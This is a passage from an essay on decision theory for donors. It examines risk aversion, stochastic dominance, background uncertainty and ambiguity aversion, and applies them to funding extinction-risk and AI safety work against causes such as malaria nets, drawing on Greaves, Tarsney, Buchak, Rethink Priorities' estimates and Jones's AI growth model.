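| | Total if the world would be worth 0 | Total if it would be worth 10 | Value of her difference | Value of the world |
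|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Steady act | 5 | 15 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Corrective act | 16 | 6 | 1 | 8.5 |

The steady act gives an even chance of 5 or 15, and the corrective act gives an even chance of 6 or 16, so the corrective act stochastically dominates the steady one. But a donor who applies the risk-weighting function x^2 to the difference she makes prefers the steady act, because the corrective act might make things worse. The same is true for any exponent above about 1.15.

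Greaves and colleagues use a similar case, with a coin toss, in which the loss can be much larger. Without the donor, the world is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. The donor can either add 10 whichever way the coin lands, or add nothing on heads and 20 or more on tails. At k = 2, she chooses the first act unless the second adds more than 40 on tails, so she would rather the world had an even chance of being worth 10 or 20 than an even chance of being worth 10 or 39.

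Stochastic dominance is a very weak requirement, and REU and nearly every other well-known decision theory satisfy it. Tarsney (2018) explains in *Exceeding Expectations* that it is hard to reject because the other option is at least as likely to reach any level of goodness that might attract someone to the dominated option.

The donor can reply that she never breaks the rule when it is applied to what she cares about. If one act gives her a better chance than another of making at least a given difference, whatever its size, she prefers it. Greaves and colleagues accept this, but think it doesn't help someone who says she is concerned for the world. The objection therefore leaves her to either give up the attitude or admit that she has another aim besides benevolence.

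Decisions about extinction can raise the same problem. One version of grant A has a one-in-a-million chance of saving humanity and a one-in-a-billion chance of dooming it. This grant raises the probability of survival by 999 in a billion and changes nothing else, so it dominates keeping the money. A donor with k = 2 keeps the money anyway, because she values the grant at about minus 20 million units.

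Her preference for grant B over the original grant A is easier to defend. Grant B adds 10,000 units even if humanity dies out, and grant A does not. If the only possible totals are zero and 10^16, neither grant dominates the other. But that model assumes the donor knows the value of everything in the universe apart from humanity's future.

### Uncertainty about everything else

*Background uncertainty* is uncertainty about the value of things that a choice does not affect. It makes no difference to someone who maximises expected value, but it can change what a risk-averse person should do, as it did for Sheila when the value of the rest of the world might have been anything from zero to a million.

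REU is sensitive to background uncertainty because it depends on how finely the chooser describes the outcomes. In an example from *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017), a gamble yields 0, 1 or 2 units with equal probability, and is worth 5/9 if r(x) = x^2. If the chooser lumps the two lower outcomes together and replaces them with their own risk-weighted value of 1/4, the gamble is worth only 4/9. Expected value theory would give the same value either way. Buchak therefore says that REU applies only to final outcomes, which specify everything the chooser cares about.

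Thoma and Weisberg apply the theory to Allais's gambles while treating the rest of the person's life as uncertain. Someone who accepts a certain $1 million may still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. They give $0, $1 million and $5 million the usual values of 0, 1 and 2, then represent this uncertainty by spreading each value into a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(x) = x^2, the certain million is worth 0.887 and the gamble that might pay $5 million is worth 0.900. She therefore takes the gamble, as she would if she maximised expected value, and Allais's pattern disappears. Thoma and Weisberg tried exponents from 1 to 10 and found none that restores it.

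The result depends on how uncertain the rest of her life is. If the standard deviation is 0.1, exponents from about 2.05 to almost 2.9 do produce Allais's preferences. Thoma and Weisberg think a standard deviation this small is implausible, because she would have to be almost certain that bad luck will not cancel out the benefit of a million dollars.

Tarsney's more general result covers every theory that respects stochastic dominance. Suppose an act is equally likely to save two lives or lose one, and the value of everything else, measured in lives, is independent of the result. For any total t, success raises the world's total value from below t to at least t if everything else is worth between t − 2 and t. Failure drops it below t if everything else is worth between t and t + 1. The range in which success matters is twice as wide. So if the probability density for the value of everything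 else never changes by more than a factor of two within three units, the act raises the chance of reaching every total, and it stochastically dominates doing nothing.

A little uncertainty is enough for this. Tarsney uses a distribution whose tails shrink exponentially and which puts 95% of the probability within 500 lives of the center. Suppose an act has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. Its expected value is positive if the chance of saving two lives is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%. So for ordinary donations, a donor who is averse to risk about outcomes should act almost exactly like a risk-neutral one.

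Long shots are different. Tarsney also proves that a sufficiently small chance of success cannot make an option dominant, however large the prize, unless the background is spread widely enough. To find out whether grant A is too much of a long shot, suppose that all value outside humanity's future follows the same kind of exponential distribution and doesn't depend on whether humanity survives. This might include past welfare, wild animals and life on other planets. If humanity has a 0.9 probability of surviving, grant A dominates grant B once the range that contains 95% of the probability extends about 27 billion units to either side of the center. (This figure and the next two are new calculations, not Tarsney's.)

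That range is less than three millionths of what is at stake in humanity's survival. It can be so small because it depends on grant B's 10,000 units divided by grant A's one-in-a-million chance, which is only ten billion. A totalist could hardly claim to know the welfare of the rest of the universe to within 27 billion happy lives. If she can't, and the distribution has tails of this kind, she should choose grant A however averse she is to risk about outcomes, even with an exponent of 180, at which grant B overtook grant A when nothing else was uncertain.

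This greatly strengthens the dominance objection. A donor with k = 2.6 who cares about her own difference still values grant A at 2.5 units and grant B at 10,000, because she subtracts the background before applying her risk function. She therefore chooses a dominated prospect in the same case that makes her attitude appealing.

Evie's gift is less likely to make a difference. If she could save a quarter of a life for certain with malaria nets, the 95% range would have to extend about 7 × 10^23 units to either side before the gift against extinction dominated the nets. Few people have a firm view about whether the universe is that uncertain, so dominance alone may not settle Evie's choice.

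Background uncertainty is also of limited use against Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction. His long miserable future is as bad as his long happy future is good, so the background uncertainty must be wide enough that a loss of 10^19 units matters little more than an equal gain. The Happy Future Fund dominates the Quiet End Foundation only if the 95% range of the background value extends at least 6.5 × 10^18 units to either side, nearly two thirds of the value of the best future. Pettigrew's four futures already cover all of human history, so this uncertainty would have to come from elsewhere, such as civilizations whose fates don't depend on ours.

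These calculations require exponential or heavier tails. With a bell curve, which has thinner tails, grant A would fail to dominate grant B because of extremely improbable low totals. But heavy tails may be realistic. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our evidence plausibly supports a distribution for the total value of the future whose expected value is undefined. Someone who relied on expected value alone could then never say that one option was better than another. Wilkinson considers risk aversion as a solution, but prefers to extend expected value theory.

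Humanity's fate can't serve as independent background risk for grant A, because the grant makes a difference only if humanity would otherwise have died out. Risk aversion about outcomes therefore keeps some of its effect. If r(x) = x^2 and the probability of survival is 0.9, it multiplies the value of grant A by about 1.8, as long as the value that the grant doesn't affect varies by much less than the 10^16 units at stake. The factor falls toward 1 only if that value varies by much more than 10^16 units. Thoma and Weisberg's conclusion that caution nearly disappears once background uncertainty is included thus applies to a health program, but not necessarily to extinction.

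### Donors who defeat their own purpose

Greaves and colleagues also argue that people who are averse to risk about their own differences can together predictably make the world worse. In their example, Rio and Renzo each choose between two projects. The safe project saves two lives for certain but does a small harm. The risky one saves either four lives or none, and if both choose it, exactly one will succeed. If r(x) = x^2, each values the risky project at one life saved, and so chooses the safe one if its harm is less bad than the loss of one life. If the harm is equivalent to losing 0.9 lives, their two safe projects together achieve the equivalent of 2.2 lives saved, whereas two risky projects would have saved four for certain.

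A stylised version for AI shows how large the loss can be. In this version, humanity will die out unless someone finds the right approach to AI safety, and exactly one of a million approaches will work. A million donors can each fund a different approach or add 20,000 units of welfare for certain. With k = 2, a donor values a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10^16 units at 10,000, so they all take the certain benefit. Together they add 2 × 10^10 units, but humanity dies out, when it would certainly have survived if they had all funded their approaches.

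Real safety projects do not divide up the possibilities so neatly. The 10,000 donors can together lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point, provided that each grant would save humanity in different circumstances. If each donor could instead add 20,000 units for certain, those with an exponent k above about 1.95 would choose the certain benefit. But if they evaluated the choice as a group, with k = 2, they would value the joint reduction at 10^12 units and the certain benefits at only 2 × 10^8.

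The failure is less clear-cut for the 10,000 donors, because there is a 99% chance that their joint reduction would not have changed humanity's fate, in which case the certain benefits do more good. Greaves and colleagues count a set of preferences as strongly self-defeating only if every stable pattern of choices does worse than some available alternative however things turn out. The preferences of Rio and Renzo and of the million donors meet that condition, but those of the 10,000 donors do not.

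A single donor can get into the same difficulty over time. With k = 2, she prefers 20,000 certain units to grant A each time she gives. But if she plans three gifts together and their effects add up, she values three A grants at 90,000 units and three certain benefits at 60,000. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when people think about a larger series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value. To the extent that the whole series should guide each choice, this counts against deciding gift by gift.

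Benevolent people can also end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them. Two friends who would be happy with either curry or pizza may fail to meet for lunch because each guesses wrongly where the other will go. Greaves and colleagues set such cases aside because the failure comes from the friends' beliefs rather than their preferences. They also prove that if people agree about the probabilities and maximise the expectation of the same measure of value, there is always at least one stable pattern of choices that avoids the problem.

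A harder case to dismiss is one in which people differ in how averse they are to risk about outcomes. In it, Hong and Liu each choose between two acts, and a coin toss determines how many lives they save together.

| | Liu chooses A | Liu chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Hong chooses A | 50 on heads, 150 on tails | 1 on heads, 201 on tails |
| Hong chooses B | 98 for certain | 49 on heads, 149 on tails |

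Neither Liu nor Hong cares who saves the lives. Liu is risk-neutral, so B is better for him whatever Hong does. If Hong's risk function is x^2, B is also better for her whatever Liu does. They then both choose B, and however the coin lands, they save one life fewer than if both had chosen A.

Greaves and colleagues respond that perhaps benevolence requires everyone to have the same degree of risk aversion, or perhaps the definition should exclude conflicts between people with different degrees. On the second response, Hong and Liu are like friends with different beliefs, whereas Rio and Renzo go wrong despite having identical attitudes. That distinction seems fair, but a critic could reasonably ask why a benevolent rule need only work well when everyone follows it to the same degree. In a talk on the paper, Greaves called the premise that pure benevolence cannot be self-defeating plausible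 but not completely straightforward to argue for.

Dislike of unknown odds can cause the same problem. Suppose one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. One ball will be drawn from each urn. Two donors each choose an urn to bet on, one betting on black and the other on red. A winning bet saves ten lives with the first urn and slightly more with the second. Each donor may prefer the first urn because she knows its odds. But if both choose the same urn, exactly one of them will win, so they would save more lives by both choosing the second. Donors who avoid AI safety because nobody knows its odds of success could likewise be avoiding an uncertainty that matters to each of them but not to the group.

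### What might justify the attitude

A defender could treat caring about one's own difference as a working rule for doing good. A donor can make an educated guess about what malaria nets will add to the world, but she has little idea how much welfare the universe will contain afterwards. So she might do best to look for likely improvements and avoid likely harm. Utilitarians sometimes defend parents' special concern for their own children in a similar way, on the grounds that parents know what their children need.

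A donor who follows this rule has to guard against dominated choices. An act can be dominated even if its worst result is better than its rival's and the background is independent of both. For example, doing nothing can be dominated even though its worst result is better than that of Tarsney's act, which either saves two lives or loses one.

The rule is also a poor fit for decisions about extinction. A donor knows her chance of saving humanity no better than she knows humanity's chance of surviving. And if she ignores how the world would go without her, she overlooks that work against extinction helps exactly when the world would otherwise go badly.

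Perhaps people want to make a difference because it gives their lives meaning. If Evie funds work to prevent extinction and humanity would have survived anyway, her sacrifice has in one sense achieved nothing, whereas saving a child would have been a real accomplishment. Greaves and colleagues suspect that this explains many donors' preferences, but they doubt that it justifies them, because a donor who finds meaning in benevolence should not find more meaning in a preference that departs from it.

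Wanting to make a large difference can also lead a person to hope for disasters. In another of their examples, Jon is going to help after a landslide. If it was severe, he will save six people and fourteen will die. If it was mild, he will save two and one will die. If he cares only about the difference he makes, he will hope it was severe. They compare this to a patient hoping for a worse illness because treatment would then add more years to their life, even though they would die thirteen years earlier. Jon's preference does no harm, since he can't choose the landslide, but it is hard to see as concern for the victims.

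Some people object to long shots for reasons other than the meaning of their own lives. Suppose a foundation moves millions of dollars from child nutrition to preventing an AI disaster that was never going to happen. An observer who had no part in this might call it a tragic waste. But that judgment relies on hindsight, like calling fire insurance a waste because the house didn't burn down. And if what matters is how much a whole community achieves, the community should consider its projects together, which favors preventing extinction, as it did for the government.

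Another defense appeals to the common belief that what an act actually causes affects its moral worth. Of two equally drunk drivers, most people blame the one who hits a child more than the one who gets home safely. Similarly, a donor might think it better to have saved someone than to have had a chance of saving many. She could count being the cause of some good as a further good, and then maximise expected value. But to prefer grant B to grant A on this basis, she would have to value being a cause as much as about ten billion happy lives, the same implausible figure that an explanation based on regret requires.

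Some people also think that improvement is good in itself. A life that begins in misery and ends in happiness can seem better than one with the same total happiness in reverse order. But the difference a donor makes is measured against what would otherwise have happened, not against how things were before. Nets may save a child in a country that is getting worse, and a project that prevents extinction may leave everything unchanged. If the direction of history matters, ending in catastrophe is particularly bad, which gives a donor more reason to prevent extinction.

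The appeal to causation seems the most promising of these defenses, because people do care about what they themselves cause, and the defense does not present this concern as pure benevolence. But the concern would have to matter a great deal to outweigh the survival of humanity.

### Revising the rule

*Better difference-making views*, a consequentialist essay, expresses sympathy for something like risk aversion about differences but rejects the standard version because it gives inaction a special status, discourages almost any act that might backfire, and counts against changing an existing plan. The essay describes several alternatives, mostly using concave curves. The figures below are original to this report and apply the same ideas to the two grants.

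One alternative is to take the risk-weighted value of moving from the default to the act and subtract the risk-weighted value of moving back. With r(x) = x^2, this gives exactly twice the expected difference, so the donor ranks the grants as a risk-neutral donor would. At k = 2.6, grant A leads grant B by 1.3 million to one, compared with a million to one under expected value. The revision removes the bias toward inaction, but also the reluctance to take long shots, which it was meant to preserve.

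An S-shaped curve keeps more of that reluctance. It gives less than proportional weight to both large gains and large losses, so a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction takes only a thousandth off the value of grant A. With an arctangent curve, for example, the donor prefers grant B if the curve reaches half its maximum height at a difference of less than about six billion units, and grant A otherwise. But she can still choose a dominated act. If the curve reaches half its maximum height at 10 units, she prefers the steady act to the corrective one in the example above. Rio and Renzo would still choose their safe projects if the harm were small enough.

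*Better difference-making views* also proposes sorting the outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. The donor compares the worst outcome of acting with the worst outcome of the default, the next worst with the next worst, and so on. The corrective act turns an even chance of 0 or 10 into an even chance of 6 or 16, so after sorting it adds 6 in both cases and beats the steady act, which adds 5. Sorting guarantees that she never prefers a dominated prospect. It also removes the large penalty for a possible accident. At k = 2, the version of grant A that might backfire is worth just under 10,000 units instead of minus 20 million.

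Sorting does not make long shots more attractive in themselves. In the simple model with two totals, a donor with k = 2.6 still values grant A at 2.5 units. But if she includes value that nobody can affect, and is uncertain enough about it that grant A dominates grant B, she must choose grant A. According to the essay, she could leave unaffected beings out, but she would then no longer respect dominance for the world as a whole. A cleverer rule would not help her, because preferring B to A when A dominates B violates dominance under any rule.

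She would also lose part of what made differences appealing. A sorted difference can compare an outcome that follows heads with one that follows tails, so it may not be a difference she would actually make in any state. Even with sorting, Rio and Renzo each still prefer the safe project at k = 2 whatever the other does, so together they save fewer lives than they could.

The remaining proposals don't treat any single option as the default. In one, the donor treats each option as the default in turn and adds up the results. If she starts from grant B, moving to grant A counts as a loss of just under 10,000 units at k = 2.6. If she starts from grant A, moving to grant B counts as a loss of about 26 billion, as it did for the donor with a standing order. Grant A therefore wins easily. The same tendency appears in the essay's example of a choice between saving one life for certain and having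 a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. This method favors the one-in-a-million chance, although a risk-neutral donor would be indifferent.

It also makes the ranking of two options depend on what else is available, so adding a third option that she would never choose could reverse her preference between the other two. If the default is a random choice among her options, the result also depends on how she counts them. For example, pressing a button has twice as much influence on the default if pressing it with the left hand and pressing it with the right count as two options rather than one.

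## What this implies for spending on AI safety and other causes

Most of the comparisons so far have used two invented grants of equal cost. A donor choosing between actual charities also needs estimates of how much good each one does per dollar, how often its projects fail, and whether they might do harm. *The CURVE Sequence*, a series of reports published in 2023 by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, includes such estimates. The series examines alternatives to expected value and whether expected value ranks reducing extinction risk above other causes.

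### Nine projects under several rules

In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy estimated how much good $1,000 does in each of nine projects, measured in years of healthy human life or their equivalent. Two are in global health. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and another organization campaigns for road safety laws in developing countries, with about a 24% chance of success. Three help animals. One persuades companies to stop using eggs from caged hens, one promotes stunning farmed shrimp before slaughter, and a hypothetical third reduces ammonia in the water where shrimp live.

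The other four projects aim to prevent existential catastrophes. Duffy divided them into a "risky" kind and a "conservative" kind, and did not model AI safety separately. The risky kind is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire, but does more good in expectation. She modeled each kind twice, once with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years and once with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

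She compared the projects under expected value and several other rules:

- Outcome risk aversion, using REU. The possible states of the world differ in whether hens suffer immensely, whether shrimp do, and whether a catastrophe destroys the value of the future.
- Difference-making risk aversion, using REU. An existential-risk project makes a difference only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, or causes one.
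- A second difference-making rule that gives harms extra weight according to their size rather than their rank.
- A rule that counts lowering the probability of catastrophe as a difference in itself, but gives extra weight to the most pessimistic estimates of how far the project lowers it.

Duffy describes levels of risk aversion using a choice between saving ten people for certain and taking a chance of saving 1,000. Someone who maximises expected value takes the gamble if the chance is above 1%. A donor with what Duffy calls a moderate level of risk aversion for difference-making REU requires a 5% chance. With a power function, that level corresponds to an exponent k of about 1.54, slightly below the 1.6 that Pettigrew calls moderate.

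The next table shows Duffy's main results, with her November 2023 corrections, converted from a logarithmic scale to ordinary numbers. The units differ between columns, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Project | Expected value | Outcome risk aversion | Outcome risk aversion with strong ambiguity aversion | Difference-making risk aversion | Lowering risk counts, with strong ambiguity aversion |
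|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, lasting 10,000 years or more | 100,000 | 20,000 | −16,000 | −200,000 | −130,000 |
| Conservative, lasting 10,000 years or more | 40,000 | 7,900 | 4,000 | −6,300 | 25,000 |
| Risky, lasting centuries | 1,600 | 200 | −160 | −2,000 | −1,300 |
| Conservative, lasting centuries | 630 | 80 | 40 | −60 | 320 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 1,300 | 1,300 | 630 | 630 | 630 |
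| Less ammonia for shrimp | 1,600 | 500 | 80 | 130 | 60 |
| Stunning shrimp | 40 | 25 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Malaria nets | 20 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Road safety laws | 20 | – | – | 7 | 8 |

Under difference-making risk aversion, all four existential-risk projects are worse than doing nothing. Even a donor who requires only a 3% chance of saving the 1,000 people, which corresponds to a k of about 1.3, would reject all four. Their values are negative because the projects could backfire, as with grant A. The rule that weights harms by their size gives similar results at a moderate setting.

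The conservative projects do much better if the donor values lowering the risk itself, not only averting a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. A long-lasting conservative project is then worth 25,000 units even with strong ambiguity aversion, while the risky one is worth minus 130,000. Ambiguity aversion therefore gives a donor reason to avoid projects that could easily raise the risk, but not to reject work to reduce extinction risk in general.

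Risk aversion also matters within global health. Road safety campaigns have about the same expected value as bed nets, but they usually fail, so difference-making risk aversion cuts their value by more than half.

In the column for outcome risk aversion, the risky long-lasting project's lead over malaria nets falls from about 5,000:1 to about 1,000:1. This is harder to interpret, because in the two-outcome model REU raised the value of preventing extinction whenever survival was likely. The fall may come from how Duffy's simulations set up the states of the world or combine uncertain estimates, so it is weak evidence that outcome risk aversion itself makes extinction work less valuable.

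Cage-free campaigns do well in every column. Duffy found them worse than doing nothing only at the highest setting of the rule that weights harms by their size. This result depends on how much hens can suffer. She assumes hens are about 90% likely to be sentient and that, if they are, their capacity for welfare averages 0.29 of a human's. If that capacity were only 0.01 to 0.04, the campaigns would probably still beat nets, but by less than a factor of ten.

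Duffy calls many of her model's inputs guesses. She ignores diminishing returns and indirect effects, and considers a single donation at one point in time. Her model also includes no future worse than extinction, so she can't use it to test Pettigrew's argument.

### How much risk a billion dollars removes

Even the shorter of Duffy's two periods may be optimistic. Arvo Muñoz Morán, who modeled the value of the future for the same series, thinks a project is unlikely to reduce the risk of extinction for more than about 50 years. His estimates of the future's value also depend heavily on assumptions nobody can check. In his model, the future is worth 110 million times as much if the risk soon falls for good and the value of each period grows with the cube of time as it is if risk and value per period both stay constant.

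Duffy avoided these assumptions in another report, which Clatterbuck (2024) summarized in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*. It counts only the next 120 to 180 years and assumes a population like today's. The result then depends mainly on how much risk a billion dollars removes, measured in *basis points* (hundredths of a percentage point). Researchers surveyed in the field typically estimate between 0.1 and 10 for an effective project. Projects that remove less than about 1.5 are roughly as good as malaria nets, and projects that remove much more are 10 to 50 times as good. Even under very favorable assumptions, reducing extinction risk is only about a hundred times as good as nets, and cage-free campaigns are at least as good as reducing extinction risk in every scenario Duffy considers plausible.

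These estimates also imply a cost for each grant in the standard comparison. Grant A lowers extinction risk by one in a million, or 0.01 basis points, so it would cost between $1 million and $100 million. Grant B adds 10,000 happy lives of a hundred years each, or a million years of healthy life. At Duffy's estimate of 19 such years per $1,000, providing that many years with malaria nets would cost about $53 million. This falls within the range for Grant A, so researchers' estimates are consistent with the assumption that the grants cost the same.

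For a donor with difference-making risk aversion, the better option depends on which estimate in that range is right. Suppose she has $53 million, her exponent is k = 2, and neither option can backfire. Preventing extinction is about 2,800 times as good as nets if a billion dollars removes 10 basis points of risk, but nets are almost four times as good if it removes only 0.1 basis points. If she has $1,000 to give, she should choose nets even on the most optimistic estimate.

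A supporter of work to prevent extinction could object that Rethink Priorities treats such work too generally. Humanity may survive one danger and die from the next, so the benefit of preventing extinction once can be short-lived. But some decisions about AI might be very hard to reverse, such as which government first controls an extremely powerful system, or how people treat the first artificial minds that can suffer. If work on these decisions changes the future permanently, estimates for a typical project to prevent extinction may greatly understate its value. However, nobody has shown that any existing project has such an effect.

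Donors are also unsure which decision rule is correct. They could assign a probability to each rule and choose the option with the highest expected moral value across all of them. This method doesn't clearly favor extinction work, because the rules' scores can't be compared without a further assumption. A donor who is most confident in expected value might fund extinction work because the stakes are so large under that rule, but they can also be large under difference-making risk aversion. For example, Duffy's long-lasting risky project scores 100,000 under expected value and minus 200,000 under difference-making REU. If those units were comparable, a donor who gave each rule a 50% probability would reject the project.

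### Choosing among projects against catastrophe

Clatterbuck uses the same findings to rank projects within a cause. A project that suits every kind of risk aversion would do some good even if no catastrophe threatens, have fairly predictable effects, and be very unlikely to make things worse.

She tentatively ranks protective equipment and air filters first among measures against pandemics. They may not have the highest expected value, but it is hard to see how they could cause a pandemic, and they also prevent ordinary illness. Technology for rapid vaccine development ranks in the middle, because it could also help someone engineer a virus. Searching for dangerous viruses or creating them in a laboratory ranks last, because people who want to cause harm could obtain the results.

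For AI, Clatterbuck ranks governance and evaluations of AI systems first. She ranks a pause lower because less responsible developers might use it to get ahead, and she ranks last the building of systems with new abilities to act on their own. She warns that this part of the talk is speculative, and it is not based on a model of the individual projects. Her criteria are more useful than the ranking because a donor can apply them to a specific proposal. For instance, a law that limits one dangerous use of AI may have more predictable effects than a treaty that changes how rival governments behave.

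Like Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, Clatterbuck suggests that people who want to avoid the worst outcomes should perhaps care more about how humanity survives than about whether it does. She says her work on the project made her less attracted to difference-making risk aversion and more averse to ambiguity, because she saw how much the estimates depended on probabilities nobody knows.

### When to divide a budget

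In her paper on charitable giving, Buchak considers a donor who has $200 for two charities, each with a 50% chance of being effective. Each $100 does 2 units of good if the charity that receives it is effective and 1 unit if it isn't. A risk-neutral donor is indifferent between giving everything to one charity and dividing the money. Whether a risk-averse donor with r(x) = x^2 is also indifferent depends on how the effectiveness of the two charities is correlated.

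| Relation between the charities | All to one charity | Half to each |
|---|---|---|
| Both are effective or neither is | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Their chances are independent | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| Exactly one is effective | 2.50 | 3.00 |

Dividing the money helps most when one charity succeeds in circumstances where the other fails. In AI safety, one research program might rely on the assumption that today's methods of training AI will keep working, and another on the assumption that they will not. A risk-averse donor could divide her money between them even if she thought one slightly better.

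These results assume that everything apart from the donor's gift is certain. Buchak describes three situations in which a donor who is averse to risk about outcomes may prefer not to divide the gift when the rest of the world is uncertain. One charity may insure against a danger that the world already faces. The rest of the world may be so uncertain that giving everything to the charity with the higher expected value stochastically dominates dividing the gift. Or other donors may already have given so much more to one charity that the best way to balance the total is to give everything to the other.

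The last situation is common for small donors. A donor who cares about humanity's prospects should ask which approaches to AI safety the whole field has neglected, rather than dividing her $200. A foundation that provides much of the field's money has a stronger reason to divide its budget. A donor who cares only about the difference she makes has a reason to divide even a small gift, as Mustafa did.

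### Insurance, lottery tickets and steady gains

Buchak also compares three programs with equal expected value. *Existential insurance* makes a very bad event less likely, an *existential lottery ticket* makes a very good event more likely, and a *steady program* provides a small benefit in almost every case. In her example, the bad event is worth −100, the good event 100, and anything else 0. The insurance lowers the probability of the bad event by one percentage point, and the lottery ticket raises the probability of the good event by the same amount. The steady program adds about 1 unit if neither event happens.

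Suppose that the good and bad events each have a 5% probability and that each program adds 1 unit of expected value. With r(x) = x^2, the insurance is worth 1.9 units, the steady program 1.0, and the lottery ticket 0.1. A risk-averse donor therefore ranks the insurance first, the steady program second, and the lottery ticket last. A donor who likes risk ranks them in the opposite order.

So when the three programs have the same expected value, no consistent attitude to risk about outcomes makes the steady one the best. This supports Greaves's claim that donors who choose a small certain benefit usually care about something other than risk in the world. AI safety work is like insurance when it prevents a disaster, and like a lottery ticket when it slightly raises the chance of an extremely good but improbable future.

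Buchak's steady program does nothing if the bad event happens, but malaria nets, like grant B, add their benefit whether or not it happens and keep their full value under REU. The value of insurance falls from 1.9 when the probability of the bad event is 5% to about 0.4 when it is 80%, so a donor who is very pessimistic about AI might still choose nets if the expected benefits were equal.

### Unknown probabilities

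*Ambiguity aversion* is a dislike of options whose probabilities are unknown. It differs from risk aversion, since a donor can dislike a coin toss although she knows the odds exactly. Buchak represents ambiguity by a set of probabilities that the donor considers possible. The donor works out the expected value of an option under each, then combines the best and worst results:

value = α × highest expected value + (1 − α) × lowest expected value

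α-maximin is one of several rules that philosophers use when probabilities are unknown. It gives the best result a weight of α and the worst a weight of 1 − α. A donor with α below one half is averse to ambiguity. If her α is 0.25, she gives the worst result three times the weight of the best.

The rule is relevant to AI because informed people give such different estimates. But uncertainty about how dangerous AI is can have the opposite effect from uncertainty about whether a grant helps.

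Suppose a donor thinks the probability of extinction could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. If grant A lowers that probability by one in a million whatever the true figure is, it adds 10^10 units to every expected value in the range, including the highest and the lowest. Her uncertainty about the probability then doesn't affect the value of the grant.

Many projects, however, would reduce the risk of extinction by a proportion rather than a fixed amount. Suppose a project would prevent extinction in one of every 100,000 cases where it would otherwise occur. The project does the most good if the risk is high, which is also when the world's prospects are worst. With α = 0.25, a donor who evaluates the world as a whole values the project as if the probability of extinction were 38%. This is above the midpoint of 25.5%, so ambiguity aversion makes her more willing to fund the project.

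A donor who cares only about the difference she makes reaches the opposite conclusion. Her worst case is that AI is fairly safe and the project accomplishes little, so she values the project as if the probability of extinction were 13%. Whether a donor cares about outcomes or about the difference she makes therefore matters for ambiguity as well as for risk.

Now suppose the donor knows the danger but not the effect of the grant. If grant A lowers the risk by between zero and two in a million, a donor with α = 0.25 values it at 5 × 10^9 units, which is half its value at the midpoint but still 500,000 times the value of grant B. If the effect could instead range from raising the risk by one in a million to lowering it by three in a million, the grant is worth nothing to her, even though the midpoint is the same.

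More generally, if the possible effects range from m − s to m + s, the grant is worth [m − (1 − 2α) × s] times the value at stake. Ambiguity rarely reverses a choice when the stakes are large and the grant can't do harm, but it can easily reverse one when nobody knows whether the grant helps or harms. That uncertainty is also why Duffy's risky projects fall below zero.

Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion can nearly cancel out. Suppose the insurance in Buchak's example might lower the probability of the bad event by anywhere from zero to two percentage points. With r(x) = x^2 and α = 0.25, the insurance's value falls from 1.9 to 0.96, just below the steady program's 1.0. Buchak concludes that someone with both attitudes may choose either program, depending on which is stronger.

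Ambiguity can also be a reason to divide a budget. Suppose one charity has a 25% chance of being effective and another has a 75% chance, but the donor doesn't know which is which. In the example with $200, giving everything to one charity is worth 2.75 units at α = 0.25, while dividing the money has an expected value of 3 either way. If both charities could have the lower chance at once, dividing the money would not reduce the ambiguity. A donor may therefore gain little by funding two AI safety projects if the doubts about both come from not knowing how future systems will work.

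Some evidence suggests that aversion to risk and ambiguity doesn't explain how ordinary donors choose charities. In *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022) let 1,506 people in the United Kingdom donate part of a small payment to real charities. Some charities were very likely to deliver a benefit, and others had a small and uncertain chance of delivering one. Neither participants' aversion to risk nor their aversion to ambiguity predicted which kind they chose. The sums were under £1, so people might behave differently with larger gifts. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that donors prefer reliable charities just because they are cautious in general.

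### Risk aversion about consumption

The economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for the sake of economic growth from AI, and how much a society should spend to reduce that risk. In both cases, risk aversion concerns how much people consume rather than the total welfare in the world. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a person who consumes an amount c in a year has the utility

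u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. The *curvature parameter* γ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ = 1, the formula becomes ū plus the logarithm of c, and utility can rise without limit. When γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū.

In the simpler of Jones's two models, using AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is currently worth about six times a year's consumption. That ratio rises as people get richer, and they should stop using AI when it reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which here is 10.

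In the other model, people face the whole risk at once. Jones calculates the greatest risk worth accepting if AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, both with current death rates and with death rates from other causes halved.

| γ | Time using AI, simpler model | Total extinction risk, simpler model | Largest one-time risk worth accepting | The same, if AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
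| 1 (1.01 in the last two columns) | 40 years | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ = 1, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold increase in consumption. With γ = 2, they stop using AI once consumption has risen by 57%. Even infinite consumption would then justify a one-time risk of only about 7%, because utility has an upper limit. Longer lives change the result so much because they don't lose value as extra consumption does. If the annual risk in the simpler model is 2% instead of 1%, people should not use AI at all with either value of γ.

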